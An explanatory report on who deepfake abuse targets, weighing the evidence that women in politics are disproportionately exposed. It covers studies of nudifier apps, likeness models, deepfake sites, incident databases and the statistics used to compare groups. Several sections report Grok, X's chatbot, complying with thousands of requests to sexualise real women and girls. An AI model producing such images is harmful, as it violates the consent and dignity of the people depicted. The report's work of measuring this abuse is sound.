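# Who deepfake abuse targets, and whether women in politics are disproportionately exposed

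## What counts as deepfake abuse, and what "disproportionate" means

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. Deepfakes came to public notice in December 2017, when users of the forum site Reddit ran a face-swapping program to make dozens of fake nudes of famous women. Reddit banned the group two months later, and many of its members moved elsewhere. In December 2025, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind such abuse, compares the two episodes and notes that the victims were still female even though the tools had changed almost completely.

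A common claim is that women in politics face a disproportionate share of deepfake abuse. In a briefing on women and AI, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) wrote that women in visible political and public roles "face higher volumes of sexualised attacks". The summary doesn't include a comparison group, and the claim could be true relative to one group but not another. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as an attack.

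A sexual deepfake shows a real person nude or sexualised without their consent. Researchers also use the terms non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) and AI-generated non-consensual intimate images (AI-generated NCII). Journalists often write "deepfake pornography", but Ding and colleagues note that activists reject this phrase because "pornography" falsely implies consent. A cheapfake misleads through ordinary editing, cropping or a false caption, without AI.

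### How one photograph becomes a fake nude

An image generator is a model that has learned from an enormous number of pictures what things look like, including naked bodies. Given a photograph of a clothed person, it can keep the face, pose and room and replace the clothed area with an invented body that matches. *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* (Ornelas, 2026) describes this as remixing existing nude photographs to match a new face and outline. The picture doesn't show the victim's actual body, but a viewer has little chance of telling. Other models put the person into a new scene or animate a single photograph into a clip of a few seconds.

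People get access to this technology in three main ways. One is the nudifier, an app or site whose only function is to digitally undress people in photographs. The user uploads one and gets a result within minutes, with no skill required. In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group cited by Ding and colleagues, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women, fully or down to a bikini.

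A likeness model takes more work. It is a small add-on to an open image generator, which anyone can download and run. Its maker leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters on pictures of one person, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As few as 20 photographs are enough, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of an anonymous image board where people request and trade fake nudes. Anyone who has the file can then make unlimited new images of that person. These files are hard to remove. After one model-sharing site banned likenesses of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of the models to another site.

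Chatbots with image editing differ from earlier deepfake tools less in technique than in where the abuse happens. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it. On X, a user could reply to a woman's own photograph with a request to Grok, and the altered picture appeared publicly in the same thread.

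The way a deepfake is made affects who becomes a victim and which victims researchers can see. There are twenty good photographs of any actor or minister, and at least one of nearly everybody. Likeness models are listed in catalogues, often under the target's name, and chatbot replies are public posts. A nudifier's output leaves no public trace unless the user shares it, so researchers probably miss the private victims of these apps more than any others.

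### Four kinds of abuse

Sexual depiction is the best studied kind of deepfake abuse. The harm does not depend on anyone believing the image is real. Ornelas interviewed a journalist in Rio de Janeiro she calls Julie, who became afraid to enter lifts full of men because any of them might have seen the fakes. The police told Julie, in effect, that she was overreacting because the photographs were not real.

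By contrast, false political statements or scenes usually work only if people believe them. For example, a deepfake might show a candidate confessing to a crime or standing beside someone they have never met. These fakes are meant to damage a politician's credibility with voters.

Impersonation fraud uses a trusted person's face or voice to get money or access. For example, a deepfake might show a minister recommending an investment, or a cloned voice might tell an employee to make a transfer. Both the person impersonated and the person who lost the money are victims, so counts of who deepfake fraud targets can differ considerably depending on which of them the researcher counts.

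Ding and colleagues include blackmail, meaning a threat to publish, in their definition of AI-generated NCII, but only when the threat is for financial gain. This would exclude one of Ornelas's cases, in which a refugee in Turkey, whom she calls Kelly, quarrelled with a colleague over politics and then received fake nudes of themself, with a threat to report them to the authorities for sex work. Blackmailers have a reason to keep the image off the open web while the threat is working, so a search of deepfake sites will miss most of their victims.

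One picture can fall into several categories. A fake photograph of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, showed her on a bed in a chemise. The image was sexualised, but it was also a false scene that Meloni felt obliged to debunk publicly.

### Where to draw the line

That picture also shows why the boundary of "sexual" matters. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a legal critique, "intimate" depictions are those that show uncovered genitals, pubic areas, anuses or female nipples, or sexual fluids. The ban on nudifiers in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which began to apply on 2 December 2026, has a slightly longer list that includes exposed buttocks and sexually explicit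 activity. Its recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that show nothing on that list. An edit that puts a politician in a bikini or a chemise therefore falls outside both definitions.

Many researchers count such edits, which makes their totals far higher. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made in the last week of December 2025 and found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days were sexualised. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center's definition included swimwear, and the researchers did not look at the prompts. The total therefore mixes fakes made without consent with other sexual images.

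Fontana and colleagues put the share at about 3%. They examined some 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image, and counted a case only if the user had asked for a sexualised version of a real person and Grok had complied. By then X had also limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The 53% and 3% figures use different definitions and cover different dates. Some of the fall may be real, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures.

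The definition matters even within that 3%. Of the conversations Fontana and colleagues counted, 60.4% involved a more revealing look, 54.1% a sexualised outfit, and 42.2% removing clothes or increasing nudity (one conversation can fall under several headings). Counting only the nudity would discard more than half of the cases and give a figure nearer 1%. Cui and colleagues took roughly that approach, first using software to remove every still image that was not sexually explicit, so a bikini edit would normally not have entered their data.

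It can be difficult to decide whether an image is a deepfake, because ordinary cameras and editing software now routinely alter pictures. Meding and Sorge (2024) argue in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* that the EU's AI Act leaves the line between legitimate photo processing and manipulation blurry.

The number of people targeted also depends on what counts as being targeted. In September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked photographs or covert pictures of women. They reported 50 members, 46 of them women, as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of only eight members, all women, were live on a site. Others had a gateway page, which sets a real person's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier,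 or a leftover search result for material that was no longer there or may never have existed. Both numbers are useful, because a reader who sees only the first will probably assume that 50 members had fake nudes online.

### Share, rate, risk ratio and odds ratio

Suppose a parliament has 300 men and 100 women, and someone makes deepfakes of 40 of the men and 20 of the women.

The share of targets is the percentage of all known victims who belong to a group. Women are 20 of the 60 victims here, or one third, so two in three victims are men. The exposure rate is the percentage of a group's members who are known victims. It is higher for women, at 20% (20 of 100), than for men, at 13.3% (40 of 300). The risk ratio is one rate divided by the other. Here it is 20% / 13.3% = 1.5, so a woman in this parliament is 1.5 times as likely as a man to be a victim.

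The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds for a group are its victims divided by its non-victims, which gives 20/80 = 0.25 for the women and 40/260 = 0.154 for the men. The ratio of the two is 1.63. Researchers often report it because logistic regression, the usual statistical method for allowing for age or seniority at the same time as sex, produces odds ratios. While victims are rare it is almost the same number as the risk ratio. When they are common it is not, as the same parliament shows if the abuse spreads:

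| Women hit (of 100) | Men hit (of 300) | Women's share of targets | Women's rate | Men's rate | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 2% | 1.3% | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 40 | 33% | 20% | 13.3% | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| 60 | 120 | 33% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 90 | 180 | 33% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6.00 |

In the bottom row, the odds ratio is 6, but it would be badly wrong to read that as "six times as likely." Real figures should be checked for the same error, including the American Sunlight Project's finding that women in the US Congress were "70 times" more likely than men to be depicted.

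The top row has a different weakness. It has so few victims that one more woman would raise the risk ratio from 1.5 to 2.25, and one fewer would lower it to 0.75, reversing the conclusion. If there are no male victims, the ratio has no finite value. This is the case for the eight members of the European Parliament who had live images, so it is better to report the counts, eight women and no men.

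Most sources nonetheless report shares, because a researcher can compute a share from data on victims alone. Fontana and colleagues found that 80.9% of target entries were feminine-presenting. Women are about half of the population, so this share suggests that women in general are more exposed than men. Drawing the same conclusion about women in politics requires knowing what share of officeholders are women in the places the data come from. The result also depends on whether researchers count people or images, since one heavily targeted woman can account for thousands of images and raise the share for her whole group.

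### Disproportionate compared with whom?

The claim that women in politics are disproportionately exposed has at least three readings. The one with the clearest test is that they are more exposed than their male colleagues, because the men and women of a parliament hold the same job and a complete list of members gives the totals needed to calculate a rate for each group.

The claim may also be that women politicians are more exposed than other women. That is harder to test, because nobody has a list of all women to search for. Private individuals make up 22.7% of target entries in Fontana and colleagues' data, but there are so many private individuals that the rate per person could still be far lower than for politicians. Cui and colleagues' data cannot be used to test this claim, because they put politicians in one "celebrity" category with actors, athletes and influencers who have more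 than 10,000 followers.

The remaining meaning of "disproportionate" is that women politicians attract more abuse than their public prominence would predict. Shultz and colleagues hold that women's risk grows with visibility and power. If so, some of the gap between the sexes might come from who holds the visible posts. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 women and 40 of 300 men in a parliament were hit, 40 of the women and 60 of the men might be well-known frontbenchers. If abusers hit 40% of frontbenchers and one in 15 of the other members, regardless of sex, they would hit 16 + 4 = 20 women and 24 + 16 = 40 men, the same counts as before. Women would still be one and a half times as likely as men to be victims, but prominence would account for the whole difference.

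A result like that would be evidence about why women are targeted at a higher rate, but it would not make that rate less real or the abuse less harmful to them. The evidence would also need careful interpretation, because a woman's prominence may itself provoke men who resent her holding power. Adjusting for prominence would then remove part of the hostility under study.

Each reading can also have a different answer for each kind of abuse. The public figures who appeared most often in Bouchaud's sample of Grok images were all men, led by Donald Trump and Elon Musk and followed by footballers. The sample covers every sort of image, including harmless jokes, so it doesn't measure abuse, but it suggests that false political scenes could mostly depict men while sexual images mostly depict women. Fraudsters want a face that people recognise and trust. Where most ministers are men, most of the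 faces fraudsters use may be men's, even if a woman minister runs the same risk as a man.

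## Counting targets on deepfake sites, in shared models and in chatbot output

The most direct way to find out whom deepfake abuse targets is to count the people depicted. Researchers have done this on a video site, in libraries of AI models made to generate images of particular people, on an image board and in Grok's replies. Their results differ, partly because each place attracts different users and some restrict whom users may depict.

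### The 98% and 99% figures

In 2019 Deeptrace, which sold deepfake-detection software, reported that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic. In 2023 Home Security Heroes, a commercial security website, reported that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99% of the victims were women. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites the two reports as showing a trend that "intensified". But the two organisations counted separately, and the difference of two percentage points could easily come from where each of them looked.

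People also use the 99% figure to measure different things. Wagner and Cetinic give it as a share of victims. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the auditing group AI Forensics, give it as the share of deepfake videos on pornographic platforms that depict women.

The 96% and 98% figures measure how many deepfake videos are sexual, not who appears in them, so they are almost no use for studying political deepfakes. Suppose 98% of deepfake videos are sexual and 99% of those show women. Women then appear in 97% of all deepfake videos even if every person in the remaining 2% is a man. A fabricated speech by a prime minister falls into that 2%. A count of online videos would also miss most cloned voices in phone scams and most fakes that pass between private accounts.

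### A video site for celebrity fakes

In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) examined what was then the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, which closed in May 2025. In October and November 2023 they collected the titles, tags and descriptions of 42,986 videos, which together had more than 1.5 billion views. Most uploaders had named the person in the video, which gave the team a list of 3,803 people. The researchers then used Google, news stories and social media profiles to record the sex, occupation and nationality of the 1,942 people with the most videos, who account for over 95% of the videos.

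Of the people they looked up, 95.3% were women. Actors made up 58% and musicians 30%, with some people in both groups. A shortage of material for faking men may reinforce the gender imbalance. Some buyers on the site's forum offered more money for a fake of a man because collections of men's faces, and footage of matching bodies, were harder to find.

Han and colleagues found 43 "geopolitical figures" among the 1,942, or 2.2%. They suggest that the number is low because the site specialised in sexual fakes rather than political disinformation. That would explain a lack of fake speeches, but not a lack of sexual deepfakes of women ministers. The site's rules probably also lowered the number. They allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, defined as people with more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok, and many members of parliament have fewer.

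The moderators enforced this rule loosely. Of the 1,942 people, 271 (14%) fell far short of it, and the team could find no online presence for 29 of them. Two users who specialised in Latin American targets had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had hardly any followers. That is almost as many people as all the political figures the team found worldwide. The 2.2% share for political figures therefore depends heavily on whether a few such users happen to be interested in politicians.

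The 2.2% also covers only the most heavily targeted people. Han and colleagues looked up only the top half of the list, and more than 40% of the people on the site appeared in a single video. A politician who appeared in only one video would most likely be in the half they did not look up, so the share of politicians among all 3,803 people could be higher or lower. Han and colleagues do not break down the 43 politicians by sex.

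Newer evidence from a similar site gives a larger count but less detail. In June 2026 US authorities seized a site on which French investigators had counted some 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The seizure warrants mention politicians, "first ladies of multiple countries", royalty and journalists. Prosecutors write warrants to establish a crime, so the list confirms that politicians were among the victims but doesn't give their number. A first lady usually holds no office, but her abusers may well be aiming at her husband's politics, so researchers have to decide whether to count her as a woman in politics.

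### Libraries of likeness models

The model-sharing site Civitai let anyone browse models that reproduce real people's likenesses until it banned them in 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. It also found that 96% of the deepfake models it examined depicted women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) merges these separate results when it describes nearly 35,000 models with "96% targeting women", since the 96% covers only the models examined.

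The 96% comes from a different and much smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 variants of two popular families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. They left out variants that hardly anyone had downloaded. From the names and descriptions, they picked out 2,083 models of identifiable people, and they judged each person's sex from the name. They counted 2,008 women (96.4%), 74 men and one non-binary person. The 34,439 models have only the uploaders' own tags, with 6,883 tagged "female" and 99 tagged "male". These tags also suggest that most of the people depicted are women, but they cover only about a fifth of the models.

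Hawkins and colleagues also looked up the people depicted in the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models. Ninety-seven depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Of the 98 models of individuals, 46 were of people in television or film, 25 of musicians, 14 of performers in adult content and 13 of internet personalities. None of the 100 depicted a politician. This is good evidence that politicians are not among the most popular targets, but weak evidence about how many politicians have a model at all, since the list leaves out the other 34,339 models.

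Wagner and Cetinic started with 33,804 Civitai models that the site had flagged as depicting a real person and used software to extract names from the file names. They then asked three language models for each person's full name, sex, country and up to three professions. They kept an entry only if at least two of the three gave the same name and country and all three gave the same sex. After merging models that depicted the same person, they had 8,243 people, each counted once regardless of how many models depicted them.

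Actors were the most common profession among both sexes, followed by adult performers among the women and "public figures" among the men. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were prominent among the countries charted. The label "public figures" is vague but probably includes many politicians. If so, politicians make up a larger share of the male targets than of the female ones. That would fit with people making models of men for satire or fake news scenes and models of women mostly for sexual images, though the data cannot confirm this. The method also favours famous people, because Wagner and Cetinic told the language models to answer "unknown" when in doubt and then discarded the uncertain entries. A first-term legislator would therefore be more likely to drop out than a president.

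The existence of a likeness model does not prove that anyone has made a sexual image with it. Civitai did not allow sexual pictures of real people on its pages, and only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy". Ghosh and colleagues studied the site's paid requests, in which a user offers a small reward to whoever makes what they want. They found 323 requests for a real person's likeness between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men, and actors were by far the largest occupational group. Only 24 of the requests were openly sexual, and 23 of those were for women. Women were also 89% of the targets in the requests that looked harmless. Some of those customers presumably wanted harmless pictures. Others had good reason not to mention sexual plans, because a model advertised with fully clothed samples can still produce nudes on the buyer's own computer.

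### Targets who are not famous

Sites and libraries that cater to fans will mostly contain celebrities. On the image board that Cui and colleagues studied, users could ask other users for a fake of anyone. The researchers collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos over 41 days in early 2026. They used two instances of Google's Gemini model to separate celebrities from everyone else, one to identify the person and one to check the identification. Together, the two instances were right on 88 of 100 test images.

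Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of the items and in 74.8% of the 16,876 requests. Cui and colleagues compare the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that abusers have shifted from celebrities to people they know. Part of this shift must be real, because a single photograph is now enough to make a fake. But the earlier researchers studied sites that catered to celebrity fakes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to change over time and how much to the choice of sites.

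The 55.8% is a share of items rather than people, so it probably understates the proportion of victims who are private individuals. Cui and colleagues identified 2,700 celebrities, who appeared in roughly 10,700 items, or about four each, and the 50 most popular accounted for 38% of those items. Non-celebrities had much less material each, usually only a few items.

Cui and colleagues counted sex only in a side analysis of the likeness models that users shared on the board. They used Gemini to classify the names in the titles of 864 sexually explicit models, and 98.6% of the models were of women. For private targets there is only anecdotal evidence, such as a provider who told customers that he or she preferred "pretty, young, women". Providers' preferences matter because there are so few providers. Sixty-one regular providers posted a fifth of all the material, and six of the ten busiest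 had opened threads with their own rules about whom they would accept.

The best evidence on private targets comes from Bouchaud and Semenzin, who put several decoy image-editing tools on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The tools looked like ordinary editors but only recorded each visitor's request and returned an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which the researchers sorted with an AI model and partly checked by hand. They found that 73% of the requests were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. The target was a minor in 6.7% of the sexual requests.

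Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of all requests, or about 39. The study captures private use that leaves no trace on public sites, and in that use the typical target is an unknown woman. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were themselves AI-generated. "Recognisable" also presumably means recognisable to the AI model that sorted the requests. If so, mayors, regional legislators and many members of national parliaments would be counted as private people.

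### Grok's public replies

The largest counts are of images made by Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reached its estimate of 3 million sexualised images by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 that Grok made between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. The Center's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sampling error in that share is less than one percentage point in either direction. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the Center's broad definition of "sexualised".

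The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days* reports that women appeared in almost two million of the three million images. That is about two-thirds, far below the 95% or more that researchers found on deepfake sites. The New York Times (2026) reviewed nine days of Grok's output and estimated that at least 1.8 million images, or 41%, were sexualised pictures of women, so the two analyses roughly agree on the number of images of women. The Center's total is higher mostly because it includes another million images, among them images of men and children. Its definition of sexualised images includes swimwear, so it would cover many pictures of men on beaches.

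Fontana and colleagues used a slower method and counted only cases where Grok had fulfilled a request to sexualise a real person. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times of day and collected about two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model, flagged 2,643 likely cases. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

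In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of those may have been consensual. Without those 57, the rate is 2.94%. Missing pictures could affect the rate more, because users or X had probably deleted some of them, and X is most likely to delete the worst. The cases also include only those that got past X's January restrictions on Grok.

Qwen3.5 then described each target, judging sex by how the person appeared in the picture and conversation. Since some pictures showed several people, the 1,526 conversations produced 1,822 target entries. Of these, 80.9% were feminine-presenting and 19.1% masculine-presenting. The roles were as follows:

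| Role | Entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content creator | 458 | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 436 | 23.9% |
| Private individual | 414 | 22.7% |
| Other | 304 | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 113 | 6.2% |
| Politician | 97 | 5.3% |

The sex figures are reliable. Two people checked a random sample of 200 entries and found that the model had judged sex correctly in 99.5% of them, but role in only 52%. The checkers also often disagreed with each other about roles before settling on an answer. Their agreement scored 0.44 for role and 0.91 for sex, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The checkers and the model usually had only the pictures, the conversation and a brief profile to go on.

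Most of the model's errors were confusions between private individuals, content creators and "other", so the 5.3% for politicians may be more reliable than the table's other figures, perhaps because a president is easier to recognise than an influencer. But at 5.3%, a sample of 200 would contain only about 11 politicians, too few to show how often the model misses one. It would presumably miss local politicians most often and count them as private individuals. Fontana and colleagues treat their 22.7% for private individuals as a low estimate because some people in other categories may really be private. Errors in the opposite direction are also possible, so it is better to read that figure as about a quarter.

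A few users also had a large influence on the results. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but the nine most active accounted for 20.3% of the cases, or about 310, which is three times the number of politician entries. If two or three of those nine had focused on one minister, the politicians' share could have doubled.

The targets named most often included men as well as women. A singer and an actress were named most, in 28 conversations each, followed by Donald Trump with 20. Elon Musk, who owns X, was also among the most frequent names, as were political leaders from Saudi Arabia, Israel and North Korea. One user's request referred to an earlier one to put Trump in a bunny costume. That is a sexualised image under the researchers' definition, but it looks more like ridicule than like the undressing of a private woman.

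Fontana and colleagues report sex and role separately, so their totals don't show how many of the 97 politicians are women. If the model coded Trump as a politician in all 20 of his conversations, men make up at least a fifth of the 97, and the other male leaders would raise that share. All 97 could be men without contradicting the 80.9%, because there are about 348 masculine-presenting entries.

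### From a share to a rate

The counts agree on the sex of the targets, though not on the size of the imbalance:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Women | Politicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | 1,942 most-depicted people on a celebrity site | 95.3% | 2.2% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 2,083 likeness models | 96.4% | – |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models | 97% | 0% |
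| Bouchaud and Semenzin | Requests to sexualise the person in a picture | 95% | – |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Estimated 3 million sexualised Grok images | about two-thirds | – |
| Fontana and colleagues | 1,822 targets of sexualising requests to Grok | 80.9% | 5.3% |

Women make up a smaller share of targets on Grok, where the definitions of "sexual" are also wider. The definitions seem to explain some of this, since women's share is higher in the one of the two Grok counts that required a sexualising request. The platform may explain the rest, because it is easier to mock a male politician in a public reply to his post than on a pornography site.

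Politicians are a small share of the targets in all of these counts, but they can still face a much higher risk than other women because they are such a small part of the population. A hypothetical country has 30 million women, 200 of whom sit in parliament. Researchers find 1,000 women in sexual deepfakes, and 20 of them are members of parliament. Politicians are then only 2% of the targets, close to what Han and colleagues found. Yet one in ten of the women in parliament is a target, compared with about one in 31,000 of the other women, a risk ratio of roughly 3,000.

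That ratio depends heavily on how many private victims researchers have missed, because they find a politician's fakes far more easily than a schoolteacher's. If there are really 100,000 victims and the 99,000 whom researchers missed are all private women, then one in 300 of the other women is a target and the ratio falls to 30. The studies of the image board and of the Hugging Face requests suggest that there are many hidden private victims, but nobody can say whether their number is nearer to ten or a thousand times the number that researchers have found.

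Researchers can compare female politicians with their male colleagues without knowing that hidden number, but they need the sex of each targeted politician and the number of men and women who hold office. None of these counts includes both. Researchers can get them by starting with a complete list of a parliament's members and searching for every name.

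## Using incident databases, where many political targets are men

Counts from deepfake sites miss most faked speeches and cloned voices, but some of those fakes make the news. Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms, and most of their entries come from news stories. In a recent tally of incidents involving US officials, taken from one of these databases, men were the subject of at least three-quarters.

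### How the databases record a case

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, which held more than 750 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. If ten newspapers cover the same fake video, the editors create one incident and attach ten reports to it. They also record which AI systems played a part, who developed and used them, and whom they harmed.

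For a deepfake of a politician, editors enter the politician's name and a general class such as "public officials". There is no field for sex, so a researcher who wants a breakdown by sex has to look up each person. Editors leave out clearly labelled satire, as well as political memes and attack images with no documented harm. This should exclude many of the joke pictures of presidents that other collections count.

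*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a largely automatic system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models classify the event as one that caused harm, one that could plausibly have caused harm, or irrelevant. Another model then generates a title, a summary and a list of "affected stakeholders" from three articles in highly ranked outlets.

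Counting targets from these entries is difficult. The title of the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) mentions one target, Raphaël Glucksmann. The summary adds his partner, Léa Salamé, and the journalist Edwy Plenel, so anyone counting from titles would record one man instead of two men and a woman. The OECD's *AI Deepfake and Generative Content Cause Widespread Harm* (2026) covers women targeted by deepfakes, shoppers misled by fake reviews and businesses that lost money to scams in a single entry, and its summary doesn't give the number of women.

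The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers only politics. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how the team starts from news stories about prominent fakes, follows the links to other articles and posts, and codes each fake by hand. They began with English-language images and videos, mainly from the United States, and included cheapfakes but left out audio. Their overview of the coding lists the target's name and type, the apparent goal of the fake and the kind of harm it depicts, but not the target's sex. The collection is growing quickly, and *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence* (Schonauer, 2026) cites a figure of more than 1,000 posts since the start of 2025.

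The "target" in this database may be someone the creator admires. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 of its fakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered the person. Just over half were flattering, and most of those were obviously unreal, such as a candidate drawn as a superhero. Only 11.6%, or about eight fakes, were both realistic and hostile. Counting everyone in the "target" field as a victim would therefore overstate the abuse several times over.

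### A tally of 156 incidents

None of the three databases publishes a count of political targets by sex. The closest substitute is an analysis by the news site Cybernews of a fourth database, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*. Resemble AI sells deepfake-detection software and collects publicly reported cases. Cybernews searched for the current US president, vice president, cabinet members, governors and members of Congress, and found 156 incidents over two years (Moore, *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicans*). Only 23 of the 602 officials had any recorded incidents, according to Compare the Cloud's *156 deepfakes of serving US officials recorded in two years*.

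The two articles name six of the 23:

| Official | Office | Sex | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump | President | Man | 90 |
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of state | Man | 13 |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Man | 12 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | House of Representatives | Woman | 9 |
| Amy Klobuchar | Senate | Woman | 6 |
| Hakeem Jeffries | House of Representatives | Man | 5 |
| 17 others | Not stated | Not stated | 21 |

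The four named men account for 120 of the 156 incidents, or 77%. If the 17 others were all men too, men's share would be 90%.

Most of this imbalance is due to Trump. Without him there are 66 incidents, and 15 to 36 of them (23% to 55%) involve women, depending on who the 17 others are. Women hold a little over a quarter of the seats in Congress, so based on these incidents they could be slightly less exposed than men or much more exposed. Among the three named members of Congress, the two women account for 15 of the 20 incidents. Men lead the full tally because of incidents involving the three highest-profile offices, all of which men currently hold.

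Neither article divides the incidents by kind of abuse. Moore writes that scammers rely on a few highly recognisable faces, but also that Trump likes to post AI pictures of himself. It is unclear how many of the 90 incidents are pictures that he posted himself.

### When one entry covers 26 people

Incident counts also depend on what editors treat as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 874* covers the American Sunlight Project's 2024 audit of Congress, which found 26 members on deepfake sites, 25 of them women. The project's press release, stored with the entry, reports 35,239 mentions of members on eleven sites. In a tally, this entry counts the same as one for a single fake audio clip of one senator.

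Suppose a researcher has ten entries. Nine are for single fake clips, each of a different male politician, and the tenth is Incident 874, the audit, which involves 25 women and one man. Counted by entry, nine in ten involve only men. Counted by person, 25 of the 35 targets, or 71%, are women. Counted by item, the nine clips are negligible next to the audit's more than 35,000 mentions, although a mention is not necessarily a separate image. All three counts are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would conclude that deepfakes of politicians overwhelmingly target men.

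The coding of Incident 874 makes the women even harder to find. The editors recorded the harmed party as "Congresswomen", so a search for politicians by name would find none of the 26, and that label leaves out the one man. An automatic classifier then put the entry under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", where few people would look for sexual abuse.

A similar audit might not count as an incident today, because Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an "issue" if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. The rule makes sense for a database of events, but it would keep the best evidence on sexual deepfakes of politicians out of incident counts.

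Grouping many deepfakes into one incident can also hide male targets. The AI Incident Database's *Information manipulation actors* lists a single entry, Incident 673, for at least 129 deepfake videos and images that circulated before South Korea's 2024 parliamentary election. Most candidates were men, so most of those fakes probably showed men. By contrast, the OECD's monitor could count a weeks-long scandal about a famous politician more than once, because it adds articles to an event for four days and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

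### Which cases reach the news

Atherton and McGregor warn that their database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and that it misses many harms to marginalised groups. They caution against reading incident counts as rates. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks each theme's share of media coverage, which can change even if the amount of harm does not.

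Press coverage also favours famous politicians, and a deepfake of a first-term legislator may not even make the local paper. Consistent with this, members of the House and Senate appeared far less often in the Cybernews tally than the leaders of the executive branch. Since Trump, Vance and Rubio are not in Congress, at most 20 of the 23 officials with an incident are members. The American Sunlight Project found 26 members on deepfake sites alone. Some of those 26 have probably left office since, but the tally must also be missing current members whose sexual deepfakes never became separate news stories.

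Sexual deepfakes seem especially likely to go unreported. A politician may prefer to ask the site to remove the image and tell nobody, because a news story would lead more people to look for it. The cases journalists cover often involve leaders. Wesolowski and Ali (2026), in *Female politicians hurt by sexualized deepfakes*, name Giorgia Meloni, Kamala Harris, Mexico's president Claudia Sheinbaum and the European Commission's president Ursula von der Leyen. Their article covers only women, so it cannot be used to compare them with men. Resemble AI accepts new cases only with a link to a public article and asks people not to upload sexual content. These precautions are reasonable, but the link requirement excludes any deepfake that no journalist has written about.

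### Invented speeches and borrowed faces

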